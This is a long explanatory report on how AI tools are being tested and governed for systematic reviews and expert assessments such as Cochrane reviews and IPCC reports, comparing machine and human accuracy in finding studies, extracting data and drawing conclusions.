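According to Cochrane's *Author Digest, March 2026* (2026), review authors must now declare any interest in an AI tool they used. However, an interest can count as a conflict only if it bears directly on the subject of the review. If an author used a screening tool in a review of compression stockings and owned shares in the company that makes it, they would have to declare the shares but probably wouldn't have a conflict under the policy. That leaves a gap, because every published review that uses a tool helps to advertise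 it.

### Fake papers and shared databases

Sarkar wants developers to stop building tools that produce one review at a time. At present, a team reviewing malaria treatments for children and another reviewing them for adults each screen studies and extract data separately, often from some of the same studies. Sarkar proposes that AI build a single database of all the malaria treatment studies and that people check it. Both teams could then start from the same data, which she expects would save days of work on an average review.

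Reynolds and colleagues proposed something similar in *Will AI speed up literature reviews or derail them entirely?*, published in *Nature* in 2025, but because they fear that AI-generated fake papers present "an existential crisis for the field". A systematic review is vulnerable to such papers because it includes every study that meets its rules. A forger can invent a trial that meets them all and reports perfect randomisation and no dropouts, and reviewers who judge bias from the published report may rate it highly. The University of Cambridge's account of the article cites a paper by the AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. That paper was an open experiment, not a fraud, but it showed that software could write a paper good enough to get past some reviewers.

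Expert reviewers already miss bad papers. Retraction Watch reports in *New system for flagging retracted papers finds scores of them* that when Cochrane began checking its more than 9,500 reviews against a list of retractions, it found dozens that included retracted studies. Most reviews that cite a retracted study remain uncorrected a year after someone has told their authors, according to the same article. The reviews Cochrane found are a small share of its total, but the check can't catch a fake that no journal has retracted. For those, Cochrane encourages authors to assess how trustworthy each study is when they update a review.

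Reynolds and colleagues want a network of databases, each covering a broad subject and hosted by a different institution. People would oversee software that continually collects and sorts new studies. If a journal retracted a study, the database would drop it and recalculate the results that relied on it. This can change a result substantially. If four equally weighted trials find an effect of 0.2 and a fake fifth trial reports 1.2, the average is 0.4, and removing the fake halves it. A printed review would keep the wrong figure until somebody updated it.

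Cochrane says it has used machine learning to identify randomised trials since 2016, and volunteers help to classify studies for its register of trials. In *Reimagining evidence synthesis for a changing world*, it concedes that "static publications cannot keep pace" with what decision-makers need, and plans to open up the data behind its reviews.

Reviews that used the same data would also repeat its mistakes, as when many local authorities rely on one synthesis, although a single correction would then fix them all. A bigger problem for critics of machine synthesis may be that a clean, checked database would remove many of their objections. An AI system that drew only on studies people had already verified would have far fewer chances to miss trials or copy figures wrongly. Experts would still have a strong claim to frame the question and interpret the answer, but a weaker claim to do the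 work in between.

### Are review organisations defending their own trade?

Review organisations have an interest in this debate, because governments would commission fewer reviews if they decided that a chatbot was good enough. Soares-Weiser reports that tens of thousands of people now reach Cochrane's plain-language summaries through AI platforms, and that many never visit the original. Cochrane also offers its data as what its *Data and tools* calls "AI-ready assets", and requires AI developers to get authorisation before they use its reviews. Thomas, who helped lead the work on RAISE, also designed EPPI-Reviewer, a program for managing systematic reviews. He declares this in his presentations, but the joint statement's list of competing interests doesn't mention it.

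Even so, these people don't act much like a profession protecting its own work. Noel-Storr, Thomas and Flemyng call the manual process "unsustainable". Moy, one of the four people who first led the work on RAISE, wants AI to speed up reviews for governments. In *What Cochrane means now*, an editorial from August 2026, Sarkar writes that "slow evidence fails just as badly as sloppy evidence". She reports that Cochrane cut the median time from submission to publication from 11.9 months in January to 8.6 in July, and is aiming for six. Those figures exclude the months or years that authors spend on a review before submitting it, so an official would still wait much longer for a new one.

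The organisations' self-interest is a reason to check their claims, and anyone can check some of them. Cochrane could publish the hours each review took with and without AI, which would show whether the tools slow reviewers down. Companies that sell the tools have at least as much at stake, and RAISE asks them for the same kind of openness.

The requirement for human oversight is harder to defend on these grounds. Authors can meet the statement's requirement for rigour by producing test results, but the oversight requirement applies however good the results are. Under the current rules, the four organisations would not accept reviews from an unsupervised system even if the reviews were sound. They might reply that somebody has to answer for a review if it turns out to be wrong. That is a reason for a person to sign it, but it doesn't show that the person's involvement makes the review more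 accurate. When Cochrane chose candidates for its trial, it also excluded tools that carry out several tasks without human oversight. Evidence on how well these tools perform will have to come from elsewhere, probably in part from the companies that sell them.

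## The case that expert assessment confers political legitimacy

In their joint statement, Flemyng and colleagues demand human oversight however well a tool performs, which is hard to justify if only accuracy matters. Some researchers argue that agreement matters too, and that certain expert bodies produce it along with a summary. They say governments tend to accept an assessment they helped to make. Governments that had no part in a machine summary could ignore it even if it were entirely accurate.

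Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* that the IPCC exists partly to create a consensus with both scientific authority and political legitimacy. They write that AI might excel at summarising the science "whilst fundamentally undermining" that consensus.

In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), Cash and colleagues argue that scientific information is most likely to influence decisions when the people concerned see it as credible, relevant and legitimate. Information is credible if the evidence and arguments are technically sound, and relevant if it bears on a choice that somebody faces. It is legitimate if the people who produced it were unbiased, respected different values and treated opposing interests fairly. A chatbot's answer could be credible and relevant even if nobody affected by the decision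 had a say in producing it.

Cash and colleagues warn that improving one of these qualities can damage another. They also define legitimacy by perception, so a body could count as legitimate by seeming fair without being fair.

### How governments approve an IPCC report

An IPCC report takes three to four years. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a workshop briefing that the IPCC has not formally endorsed, describes the process:

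1. Experts draft an outline, and the 195 member governments agree on the scope. About 240 people attended the drafting meeting for the seventh assessment, which is now under way.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, usually five or six for every place. The elected leaders of each working group choose among them.
3. The authors write a draft, and outside experts comment on it.
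4. The authors write a second draft and a first version of the Summary for Policymakers. Experts and governments comment on both.
5. The authors revise everything again, and governments comment on the final draft of the summary.
6. Government delegates meet and approve the summary line by line. They accept or reject the full report as a whole.

The mitigation volume of the IPCC's sixth assessment drew 32,000 comments from experts and governments. Authors must answer every comment, by accepting it or explaining why they don't, and the IPCC later publishes the comments and responses. Authors also rate their confidence in each finding by the quality of the evidence and how far the studies agree. After governments approve the summary, the authors may slightly revise the full report to match it, which the IPCC calls "trickle-back".

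The member governments try to decide everything by consensus, so a delegation that dislikes a sentence has to object during the meeting and either win a change or let it stand. According to Buck and colleagues, governments don't usually question the approved summary later, in the UN climate negotiations. Negotiators can then argue about who should cut emissions without first arguing about whether the planet is warming.

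This is a good reason to keep the approval meeting, but a weaker reason to keep people in every earlier step. If a machine drafted the summary and governments approved it line by line, they would still have agreed to it. Buck and colleagues would reply that the discussions also matter, because hundreds of scientists from different fields reach a shared understanding through them. Governments also care who the authors are. At a March 2026 plenary, Russia said that the IPCC must consider governments' recommendations of experts if people are to trust the reports, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026). Neither point seems to rule out using a machine to search for papers.

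### Four scenarios and the threat of rival reports

Buck and colleagues imagine four futures that differ in how far society trusts AI and how much of the work AI does. They present these futures as thought experiments, not predictions.

| | AI does most of the work | People direct the work |
|---|---|---|
| Society trusts AI | "Rise of the agents": AI agents search the literature and update draft chapters, while authors check the results | "Superior truth machine": people still write the reports, but many readers trust AI versions more |
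| Society distrusts AI | "Public backlash": any use of AI damages the IPCC's reputation | "Anticipatory resistance": authors limit their use of AI and struggle with the number of studies |

In the "superior truth machine" scenario, groups with an agenda could have AI write "shadow versions" of an IPCC report from the same literature and use them to contest its findings. Readers could then choose whichever version suited them. The groups could even do this during the review, then complain that the IPCC had ignored better, AI-assisted input.

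Rival reports existed before generative AI. In 2009 the Heartland Institute, an American think tank, published one in the name of a "Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change". AI would make them much cheaper to produce, so a campaign group could publish one for every IPCC draft. Some might be useful, for instance by finding studies the IPCC had missed. But if there were dozens, governments would need an agreed way to choose between them, which the IPCC already provides.

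Buck and colleagues consider having each chapter team produce an AI version of its chapter and justify every difference between the two. They think this could show what the experts add, but could also exhaust and demoralise them. It could also help catch errors, because a difference that a team couldn't explain might be the team's own mistake.

*Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*, the 2026 journal version of the working paper, discusses whether the IPCC should offer an official chatbot. Two policymakers who asked it about melting permafrost might get subtly different answers, which would weaken the single account that governments had negotiated. Developers can make a model's answers more predictable, but it may then repeat the same misreading to everyone. A chatbot that only quoted approved paragraphs would avoid much of this problem, but it would be little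 more than a search engine.

### What the IPCC has decided about AI

One of the four, Alaa Al Khourdajie, also wrote an essay for *PLOS Climate* in September 2025, *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*. Al Khourdajie (2025) favours expert-led AI that supports experts' work without replacing them.

The IPCC's working rules are similar. The working groups' leaders gave authors a guidance note on AI for a special report on cities, the first product of the seventh assessment. Under the October 2025 version, which the IPCC briefing describes, authors may use AI for tasks such as searching, translating and organising data, as long as they document and verify what it does. They should not use it to write assessment text, draw scientific conclusions, create summaries or develop figures. Each chapter team must declare its use of AI, and IPCC staff check everything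 that authors submit.

These rules keep AI out of the writing, but a search tool can still affect the conclusions because it determines which papers the authors see. Authors would struggle without such tools. The sixth assessment cited about 60,000 references, and the climate literature doubles roughly every five or six years.

As of March 2026, the IPCC's member governments had not adopted a general policy on AI. They approved a workshop on the subject in February 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). The workshop took place a year later, and the IPCC said beforehand that its recommendations would guide the seventh assessment's leaders and authors. At the March plenary, AI was among twelve topics that the IPCC's leadership had proposed for a review of the panel's procedures. Kenya, Belgium, India and Brazil called for guidelines, Iraq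 welcomed the time AI could save, and Russia said that authors should not treat AI as an authoritative source. Governments couldn't agree on how to run the review, so they postponed it to future sessions, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

Buck and colleagues had expected something like this, since a comprehensive policy needs the consent of every government. If the IPCC's work gets its legitimacy from agreement among governments, its rules on AI don't yet have that legitimacy.

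### How much evidence is enough

There is also a philosophical argument for involving people who can answer to the public. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argues that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

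Suppose two teams review the same ten studies of a food additive, and both conclude that there is an 80% chance it is safe. Let $p$ be that chance, $a$ the harm done by approving a dangerous additive, and $b$ the harm done by banning a safe one. Approval does less expected harm than a ban when:

$$(1-p)\,a < p\,b,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{a}{a+b}$$

The first team considers the two mistakes equally bad, so it needs a probability above 50% that the additive is safe, and it writes that the additive is safe. The second team considers wrongly approving the additive nine times as bad, so it needs a probability above 90%, and it writes that nobody has yet shown the additive to be safe. The teams agree about every study and every number, but a minister who reads only their conclusions would think they disagree about the science.

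A machine that writes "safe" or "not shown to be safe" also applies a threshold, perhaps one it learned from its training data. No one may have chosen that threshold, and the minister may not know it exists.

One remedy is to report the 80% probability and let the minister decide what to do. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed this in 1956, and the IPCC does something similar when it uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66%. Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports 80% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 80%, which takes the same kind of judgement.

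Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), shows that scientists also make such judgements earlier in research. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who calls a borderline slide cancer risks a false alarm, and one who doesn't risks missing a real danger. The data a reviewer uses to calculate a probability already reflect many such choices.

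This argument shows that somebody has to make value judgements, and in a democracy it should probably be somebody the public can hold to account. It doesn't show that experts are the right people, since a toxicologist has no special authority over how many false alarms a country should tolerate. A machine could help by writing the conclusion under several thresholds, so that the minister sees at which threshold it changes.

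The IPCC briefing goes further and states that AI cannot assign confidence ratings or handle questions about values, and that steady improvement won't remove these limits. It cites research in which general-purpose language models were overconfident. This overconfidence is a good reason to test the models before relying on their ratings, but it hardly shows that no future system could rate confidence well.

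### What agreement costs, and who is left out

Governments don't negotiate most reviews. Officials can use the truancy review even though no ministry approved it line by line. On a narrow question like truancy, the minister who makes the decision can answer for it in parliament, so the review itself may not need political legitimacy. The argument from agreement applies best to a few bodies, such as the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, whose findings many governments must accept before they can bargain.

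The need for consensus among governments can weaken what a summary tells its readers. In 2014 governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income from the IPCC's summary on mitigation, as Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, who had helped to write the report, describe in *Political implications of data presentation* (2014). The full report kept the material, but few ministers will look there, since full reports are long: those of the sixth assessment run to between 2,000 and 3,000 pages each. An AI system could help, without replacing anyone, by comparing the approved summary with the full report and listing what governments took out.

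The pressure continued at the March 2026 plenary, where Saudi Arabia, with India's support, wanted the IPCC to delete an account of a workshop on climate tipping points from a progress report. The chair refused, and the meeting moved on without formally taking note of the report.

Consensus also takes time. Governments have argued for years about whether to finish the three main reports in 2028, in time for the Paris Agreement's next global stocktake, or continue into 2029. An October meeting in Ethiopia narrowed seven options to four before running out of time (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). A December session agreed a budget for 2027 but put off the timeline again, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Cash and colleagues had this sort of conflict in mind. Some developing countries want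 more time to take part properly, which would make the reports more legitimate, but reports that miss the stocktake would be less relevant to it.

Governments can also agree on figures with ordinary analytical weaknesses. The sixth assessment drew some of its findings from a large collection of emissions scenarios, and some modelling teams had contributed far more of these than others. *Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings* (2025), from the Norwegian climate research centre CICERO, found that the model with the most scenarios considerably influenced several key results, including emissions cuts by 2030.

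Expert panels leave people out as well. The IPCC favours peer-reviewed literature, which makes it hard to include oral Indigenous knowledge. The vast majority of its references are in English. Only 106 of the 195 member countries sent representatives to the March plenary, and many small island states were absent. If legitimacy depends on fair treatment, these are serious failings.

AI could reduce some of the inequalities among authors. Buck and colleagues cite a survey in which non-native English speakers needed 91% more time to read papers and 51% more to write them, so banning AI translation would favour authors who already have the advantage. But models learn mostly from English text and research from rich countries, and could reproduce the same bias while appearing neutral.

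### Where the three positions part

Better evidence on the accuracy of AI tools could settle much of the dispute between Moy, who wants to use them to speed up reviews, and Sarkar, who thinks they are far from ready. It would do less to persuade Buck and colleagues, because even a perfectly accurate summary wouldn't commit any government to its findings.

A tool's hidden reasoning matters more to a government that has to persuade its opponents, or has a legal duty to give reasons for its decisions, than to an official who only wants a good answer and has seen the tool perform well.

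Review organisations rely on human checking to catch errors, so its value to them depends on how many it catches. A check might also add political legitimacy, even when it finds no errors, because a named person has taken responsibility for the summary. That legitimacy would be undeserved if the person had signed without reading it.

The stakes affect all of these judgements. A ministry that wrongly funds a mentoring scheme can cancel it the following year, but a country that builds its sea defences too low may live with the mistake for decades. Machines could reasonably do more where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. Deciding how much harm is acceptable is, on Rudner's account, another value judgement.

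## How accurately machines find studies and extract their data

Moy and Sarkar disagree partly about how many mistakes machines make compared with people, which researchers can measure. Machines and people can both miss a relevant study, keep an irrelevant one or copy a figure wrongly. Researchers usually test an AI tool by giving it the question from a finished review and comparing its choices with those of the original reviewers.

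### Two kinds of screening error

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of eligible studies that a screener keeps. Specificity is the share of ineligible records that a screener rejects. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao et al., 2025) compared an AI system called otto-SR with human reviewers. The table below applies the paper's rates to a hypothetical search that returns 10,000 records, of which 50 are eligible.

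| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Eligible studies missed | Ineligible records kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| otto-SR | 96.7% | 97.9% | about 2 of 50 | about 209 of 9,950 |
| Human reviewers | 81.7% | 98.1% | about 9 of 50 | about 189 of 9,950 |

Missing an eligible study usually does more harm than keeping an ineligible one, because reviewers can still exclude a study when they extract its data but seldom recheck a record they have rejected. At these rates, a team using otto-SR would have about 20 more ineligible papers to exclude and would gain seven or eight eligible ones.

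Both screeners keep far more wrong records than right ones, because eligible studies are so rare. Precision is the share of kept records that are eligible. If $s$ is sensitivity, $c$ is specificity and $p$ is the share of all records that are eligible, then:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+(1-c)(1-p)}$$

In the example, $p$ is 0.5% and otto-SR's precision is about 19%. If half the records were eligible, the same system would have a precision of 98%. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* reports a similar drop. Precision reached 92.7% on a balanced set of 800 records, but ranged from 0.4% to 9.6% on 119,695 records from the searches for 23 Cochrane reviews. At 0.4%, screening keeps 250 records for every eligible one. A ministry should ask what share of the test records were eligible before trusting a high precision score.

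Overall accuracy is even less informative. A program that rejected all 10,000 records in the example would be 99.5% accurate.

### The otto-SR study

Users of otto-SR upload the records from a search, according to the project's website, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, Arora and Cento, 2025). OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then screens the records, and another OpenAI model, o3-mini-high, extracts the data. Unlike AutoSynthesis, otto-SR doesn't search for papers itself.

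Cao and colleagues tested otto-SR in four phases. In the first, otto-SR and graduate-level researchers screened 32,357 records from five published reviews, with the results in the table above. The correct answers were the original reviewers' decisions after full-text screening, so a screener would be marked wrong for keeping a study that those reviewers had wrongly rejected.

The second phase covered the extraction of 4,495 data points from 495 studies. otto-SR got 93.1% right and the human researchers 79.7%. Here the team measured accuracy against a standard based on a blinded check of the original reviews' data, rather than assuming those data were correct.

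The third phase compared otto-SR's judgements of bias in 345 studies with a standard produced in the same way. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, otto-SR scored 0.98 for randomised trials, 0.95 for non-randomised studies and 0.74 for studies of diagnostic tests. The team didn't compare it with human researchers in this phase.

In the last phase, otto-SR reproduced and updated the main analysis of all 12 reviews in one issue of the Cochrane Library, starting from 146,276 records. In the typical review, it wrongly excluded no studies. Across all 12, it found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Two people reviewed every discrepancy and verified the screening and extraction results before the team ran new meta-analyses. Two reviews gained a statistically significant result (one that chance alone would rarely produce), and one lost statistical significance.

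Some of the 50 extra studies may have appeared after Cochrane's original searches, so Cochrane didn't necessarily overlook them all. The new results are still good evidence for Moy's argument that reviews need frequent updating. They are weaker evidence for leaving the work to a machine, because two people checked otto-SR's output, and the results don't show how the meta-analyses would have come out with its mistakes left in.

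In a May 2026 conference abstract, which appeared in a supplement to *Value in Health*, Cao calls the performance "superhuman" and says that otto-SR did about 12 work-years of reviewing in two days. The abstract doesn't mention the human checks, so the two days may not include them. The full paper has been public as a preprint since June 2025, but no journal seems to have published it. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the team had not released the tool to the public as of 2026, so other researchers can't easily try it on their own reviews.

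### How many mistakes people make

otto-SR's advantage depends partly on how good its human rivals were. Elicit advertises a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 93% for its own abstract screening, and puts two human reviewers at 98% and 69%. In the example with 10,000 records, reviewers like these would miss only one eligible study, not nine, but they would keep about 3,085 ineligible ones. They seem to keep anything doubtful and sort it out later.

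The 98% is plausible for two careful people. Flemyng and colleagues estimate that a single screener misses about 13% of relevant studies, so two who made mistakes independently and kept every record that either of them wanted would miss $0.13^2$, or about 1.7%. But two people are likely to misjudge the same vaguely written abstracts, so they would probably miss more than that. In the test on 800 records, the best human sensitivity was only 77.5%. otto-SR's sensitivity is well above that and slightly below Elicit's.

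Tahmasebi and colleagues cite a human error rate of around 15% for data extraction. The researchers in the otto-SR study got about 20% wrong, compared with 7% for otto-SR.

A single serious error can matter more than many minor ones. Suppose a trial with 100 pupils in each group finds that a programme reduces absence by an average of two days, with a standard deviation of ten days. Hedges' *g* is then about 0.2. Papers often also report the standard error, which here is one day for each group. A reviewer who copies it in place of the standard deviation gets a *g* of 2, ten times too large. In a count of errors, this mistake has the same weight as rounding 9.87 days to 9.9.

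### When the machine has to search

An AI tool can miss many more studies when it has to search for them itself. Clark, Barton and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, reviewed 19 comparisons of AI with human reviewers, three of which tested searching. In one of the three, the AI needed at most 57 minutes to design its searches, while people needed nearly 11 hours. But across all three, the AI tools missed between 68% and 96% of the studies that people had found.

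Later results are much better. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) describes a test in which a language model wrote the searches for 81 reviews. The searches found 62% of the target studies on average, and better instructions raised that to 87%. With those instructions, 62 searches found every target study, but three found none. A librarian would probably notice a search that returned nothing useful, but an official who saw only the finished summary might not. The test left out reviews whose searches returned more than 1,000 records, so it provides little evidence about large topics.

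The World Bank tested how well its tool, ImpactAI, finds studies on the kind of question that ministries ask. ImpactAI searches a database of randomised trials of development programmes, which then held 7,354 trials. In November 2026, the bank's *The evidence AI leaves behind* reported how many of the trials in 29 systematic reviews the tool could find in that database. Searching by catalogue labels, such as the programme tested and the outcome measured, found 45% on average. Searching by meaning, with a language model judging each candidate, found 85%, and combining the two methods found 88%.

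Searching by label fails when the catalogue has no label for the user's topic. One user asked what helps households recover from natural disasters, but the catalogue had labels only for drought, climate change and conflict. Searching under drought would have missed studies of floods and earthquakes.

Searching further brought small gains. The tool found about 83% of the trials after screening the 1,000 closest results, and 85% after screening 2,500. The deeper search took a median of 77 seconds, compared with six seconds for the labels. Few ministries would mind waiting another minute, so a policy tool has little reason to screen only the top few results. But the World Bank counted only trials already in its database. If the database held 80% of the trials in a review, a search that found 88% of those would find about 70% of the total.

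### When the machine has the right studies and leaves them out

In *MetaSyn*, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) tested what AI systems do with studies after finding them. They took 422 meta-analyses from Nature Portfolio journals, recorded each one's question and eligibility rules, and put the included studies into a collection of 140,585 articles, along with many that looked relevant but were ineligible. They ran the systems on 86 of the questions.

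The best search method put 91.7% of the right articles among its top 200 results. A language model then read the 200 titles and abstracts and wrote a report listing the studies it included. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best, listing 51.2% of the right articles, while GLM-5.1 listed 51.0% and GPT-5.4 listed 48.4%. Between 71% and 77% of the articles they listed were right.

More surprisingly, GPT-5.4 did no better when the researchers gave it only the right articles. It still named just 48% of them, and eight of its 86 reports included no study at all. Its reports were short, but that only partly explains the omissions. When the researchers put the right articles ahead of the others, taking the first 12 would have captured 74% of the right ones, but GPT-5.4 named 49%.

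Some of this may reflect how the model writes reports, since a readable summary might cite only the most useful studies. But Xie and colleagues also built a system that explicitly decided whether to keep each article, and it kept only 49% of the right articles it had found. The system had to write its own eligibility criteria and judged articles by their titles and abstracts, which probably made the task harder.

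Two research agents, which search repeatedly before they write, named even fewer articles: about five per report, compared with an average of 29 studies in the original reviews. Three-quarters of the articles they listed were correct, so an official who checked the references would find most of them sound and could easily conclude that the report was complete.

High overall accuracy can hide missed evidence. GPT-5.4 classified 95.1% of the 200 articles correctly even though it left out half of the evidence, because most of the articles did not belong in the review.

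An earlier version of the benchmark had 442 meta-analyses and a best score of 52.7%. That score is a fair warning against asking a model to read 200 abstracts and write a summary in one go, which is roughly the way many quick policy tools work. Pacheco-Torgal (2026), in the blog post *The 52.7% Problem*, goes too far in taking it as proof that AI can't be trusted with evidence, because the benchmark didn't include a pipeline as carefully built as otto-SR.

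### Missing data and wrong data

In *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, Kharawala, Jindal and colleagues report a two-year blinded evaluation. They compared AI output with reviews that people had completed by hand, and experts supervised the AI throughout. All five authors work for Bridge Medical Consulting, a British consultancy.

The data the AI extracted were almost always right. Across 51,352 data points, median accuracy was 100%, but median completeness was only 92%. The AI left out more when a study had many subgroups, a lot of data or results that weren't statistically significant. The last of these is the most worrying for policy because if a tool tends to skip the results of programmes that made no clear difference, the average of the remaining results will be too favourable, even though every number is correct.

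*What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) tested three models on medical trials and reports the same pattern, with all of them precise but often leaving out key information. A person who checks each extracted number against the paper would catch the wrong ones but could still overlook missing ones. To find those, checkers would need to start from the paper and look for what wasn't extracted.

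Screening results were more mixed. On titles and abstracts, the AI in the two-year evaluation kept 89–98% of the studies that mattered to the finished review. On full papers, the team set it to avoid missing anything. It kept at least 99% of the eligible studies but rejected only 6–22% of the ineligible ones, so a reviewer would still have to read most of the papers. Kharawala and colleagues conclude that AI is a very strong aid to experts but can't yet work independently.

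### Why the results disagree

The tests gave the machines very different jobs, as the table shows.

| Test | What the AI had to do | Eligible studies found or kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Screen records from an expert search | 96.7% |
| Kharawala and colleagues | Screen titles and abstracts from an expert search | 89–98% |
| World Bank | Search its own database of trials | 85% by meaning, 88% with labels added |
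| Xie and colleagues | Search a fixed collection, then name the included studies | 51.2% at best |
| Clark and colleagues, three early studies | Design a search from scratch | 4–32% |

Losses accumulate from one step to the next. If a search finds 85% of the eligible studies and the screener keeps 96.7% of those, the review ends up with 82%. otto-SR's score covers only screening, so a government that bought such a system without an expert search would get a worse result than that score.

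The breadth of the question also affects accuracy. The 12 Cochrane reviews that otto-SR updated had originally included about five studies each, and Cochrane reviews tend to set precise rules about patients and treatments. The Nature Portfolio meta-analyses covered social science and the environment as well as medicine. For each of the two hardest questions, the best search found fewer than 30% of the right articles in its top 100. One of these questions was how women take part in delivering water and sanitation programmes, which few papers mention in their titles. Social policy questions are often more like this one than like a question about a drug.

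The choice of model also matters. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* compares three models on the same five reviews. When screening titles and abstracts, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found at least 90% of the eligible studies in every review, while Qwen 2.5 found between 77% and 89%. The studies in Clark and colleagues' review date from before 2025, so their poor results are weak evidence about current tools. But a newer model doesn't guarantee a better result, since otto-SR's GPT-4.1 is older than the GPT-5.4 that did badly on MetaSyn. The instructions and the steps around the model seem to matter at least as much.

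Good instructions can also make a tool perform better in a test than it would in practice. Clark and colleagues found that many researchers already knew the right answers when they tested a tool, or adjusted their instructions until it performed well. A department with a new question can't do this because it has no known answers to check the tool against. For a similar reason, when Cochrane chose candidate tools for its own trial, it gave lower priority to those that left users to write their own instructions.

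### Cochrane's CESAR trial

Few researchers have tested AI tools in reviews that are under way. *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis* (Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) covers 222 studies of such tools. Only one was a randomised trial, and only nine reported any effect on time or workload.

CESAR is meant to fill that gap. In *Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)*, Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026) use an adaptive platform trial, a design from drug research. In such a trial, several treatments share one control group, and researchers can drop a treatment that performs badly or add a new one without starting again. In CESAR, the treatments are AI tools and the control is the ordinary human process. The design suits this field because a tool may be out of date before a conventional study of it appears.

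In the trial, Gartlehner and colleagues randomly assign 10 to 15 Cochrane review updates to one of two tools, Laser AI or Nested Knowledge. For abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction, they compare people working alone with people helped by the tool and with the tool working alone. They record the total time to a verified result, which should show whether Sarkar is right that the tools slow reviewers down. They also run each fully automated task ten times in one day to see whether the answers change.

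The researchers rate errors by the harm they could do. A major error, if uncorrected, could lead to a wrong conclusion, while an inconsequential one probably wouldn't affect how people read the data. They will also trace how errors change the meta-analysis and the certainty grade. In *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?*, Gartlehner says that nobody has measured these effects before, although many people assume AI is acceptable as long as it doesn't change a review's findings.

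Because there is no agreed standard, the team based most of its limits on surveys of what users expect. It drops a screening tool if its measured sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data, is below 95%. A tool that found 45 of 50 eligible studies could stay, while one that found 450 of 500 would be dropped, because the larger sample gives a narrower range. For data extraction, the team drops a tool if more than 3% of items contain major errors.

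People may be unable to meet these limits themselves. The human reviewers in the otto-SR study, with a sensitivity of 81.7%, would probably have failed the second screening test. The scores of the people in CESAR's control group will therefore matter, because a tool could fall short of users' expectations and still do better than the reviewers it would replace.

In September, Cochrane (2026) said it expected findings from CESAR "later in the year", but none had appeared by early December. The findings will apply most directly to reviews for which experts have already written the protocol and designed the search. CESAR doesn't test searching, the stage at which AI tools have missed the most studies.

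## How often machine conclusions match expert conclusions

An AI system can find the right studies, copy every figure correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose that combining the trials of a school mentoring programme gives an estimate of two extra days of attendance per pupil a year, with a 95% confidence interval from one day fewer to five days more. One writer reports that mentoring doesn't work, because the result isn't statistically significant. Another reports that it adds two days. A careful reviewer would write that mentoring may add a couple of days, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure. All three use the same correct numbers, yet a ministry might act differently on each report. Tests of otto-SR and similar tools have mostly measured the steps before drawing a conclusion.

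*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested only the last step of a review, drawing conclusions from the studies. The researchers gave 24 models the articles behind each of 284 findings from 100 Cochrane reviews. The models had to answer whether a treatment made an outcome higher, lower or no different, or whether the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient. DeepSeek V3 did best, matching the reviewers on 62.4% of the findings. The models did worse when the evidence was less certain or the studies disagreed, and all of them were less sceptical of weak studies than the experts were. The study used models available in 2025, and they had only the abstract for about two-thirds of the articles, although the researchers dropped questions they thought the supplied text couldn't answer.

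*Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (Shafqat, Patterson and Liss, 2026) found a similar drop when it tested four systems on 244 documents about AI and work, a mix of journal articles, industry reports, policy briefs and news. GPT-5 kept 91.8% of the relevant documents, and the systems extracted more than 90% of titles and sources correctly. The systems did worst at interpreting and combining the documents. The gap between extraction and interpretation would probably be smaller in a real review, because extracting a trial result is much harder than copying a title.

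### How SciConBench scores a conclusion

SciConBench tests research synthesis from the question to the written conclusion. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark, which researchers at Princeton and other universities built from Cochrane reviews. A language model turns each review's objectives into a question. An AI agent then searches the web and writes a one-paragraph answer, which the researchers compare with the review. By October 2026 the benchmark had 9,214 questions. For their main test, the researchers used the 268 reviews published after January 2025, the latest training cutoff of any model tested, so that no model could have learned the answers in training.

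To compare the two texts, language models split the agent's paragraph and the review authors' conclusions into single facts. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, acts as judge. It labels each of the agent's facts as supported by the review, contradicted by it or not supported. It also checks whether the agent covered each of the authors' facts. The scores are:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{S}{n}\left(1-\frac{C}{n}\right),\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{R}{m},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

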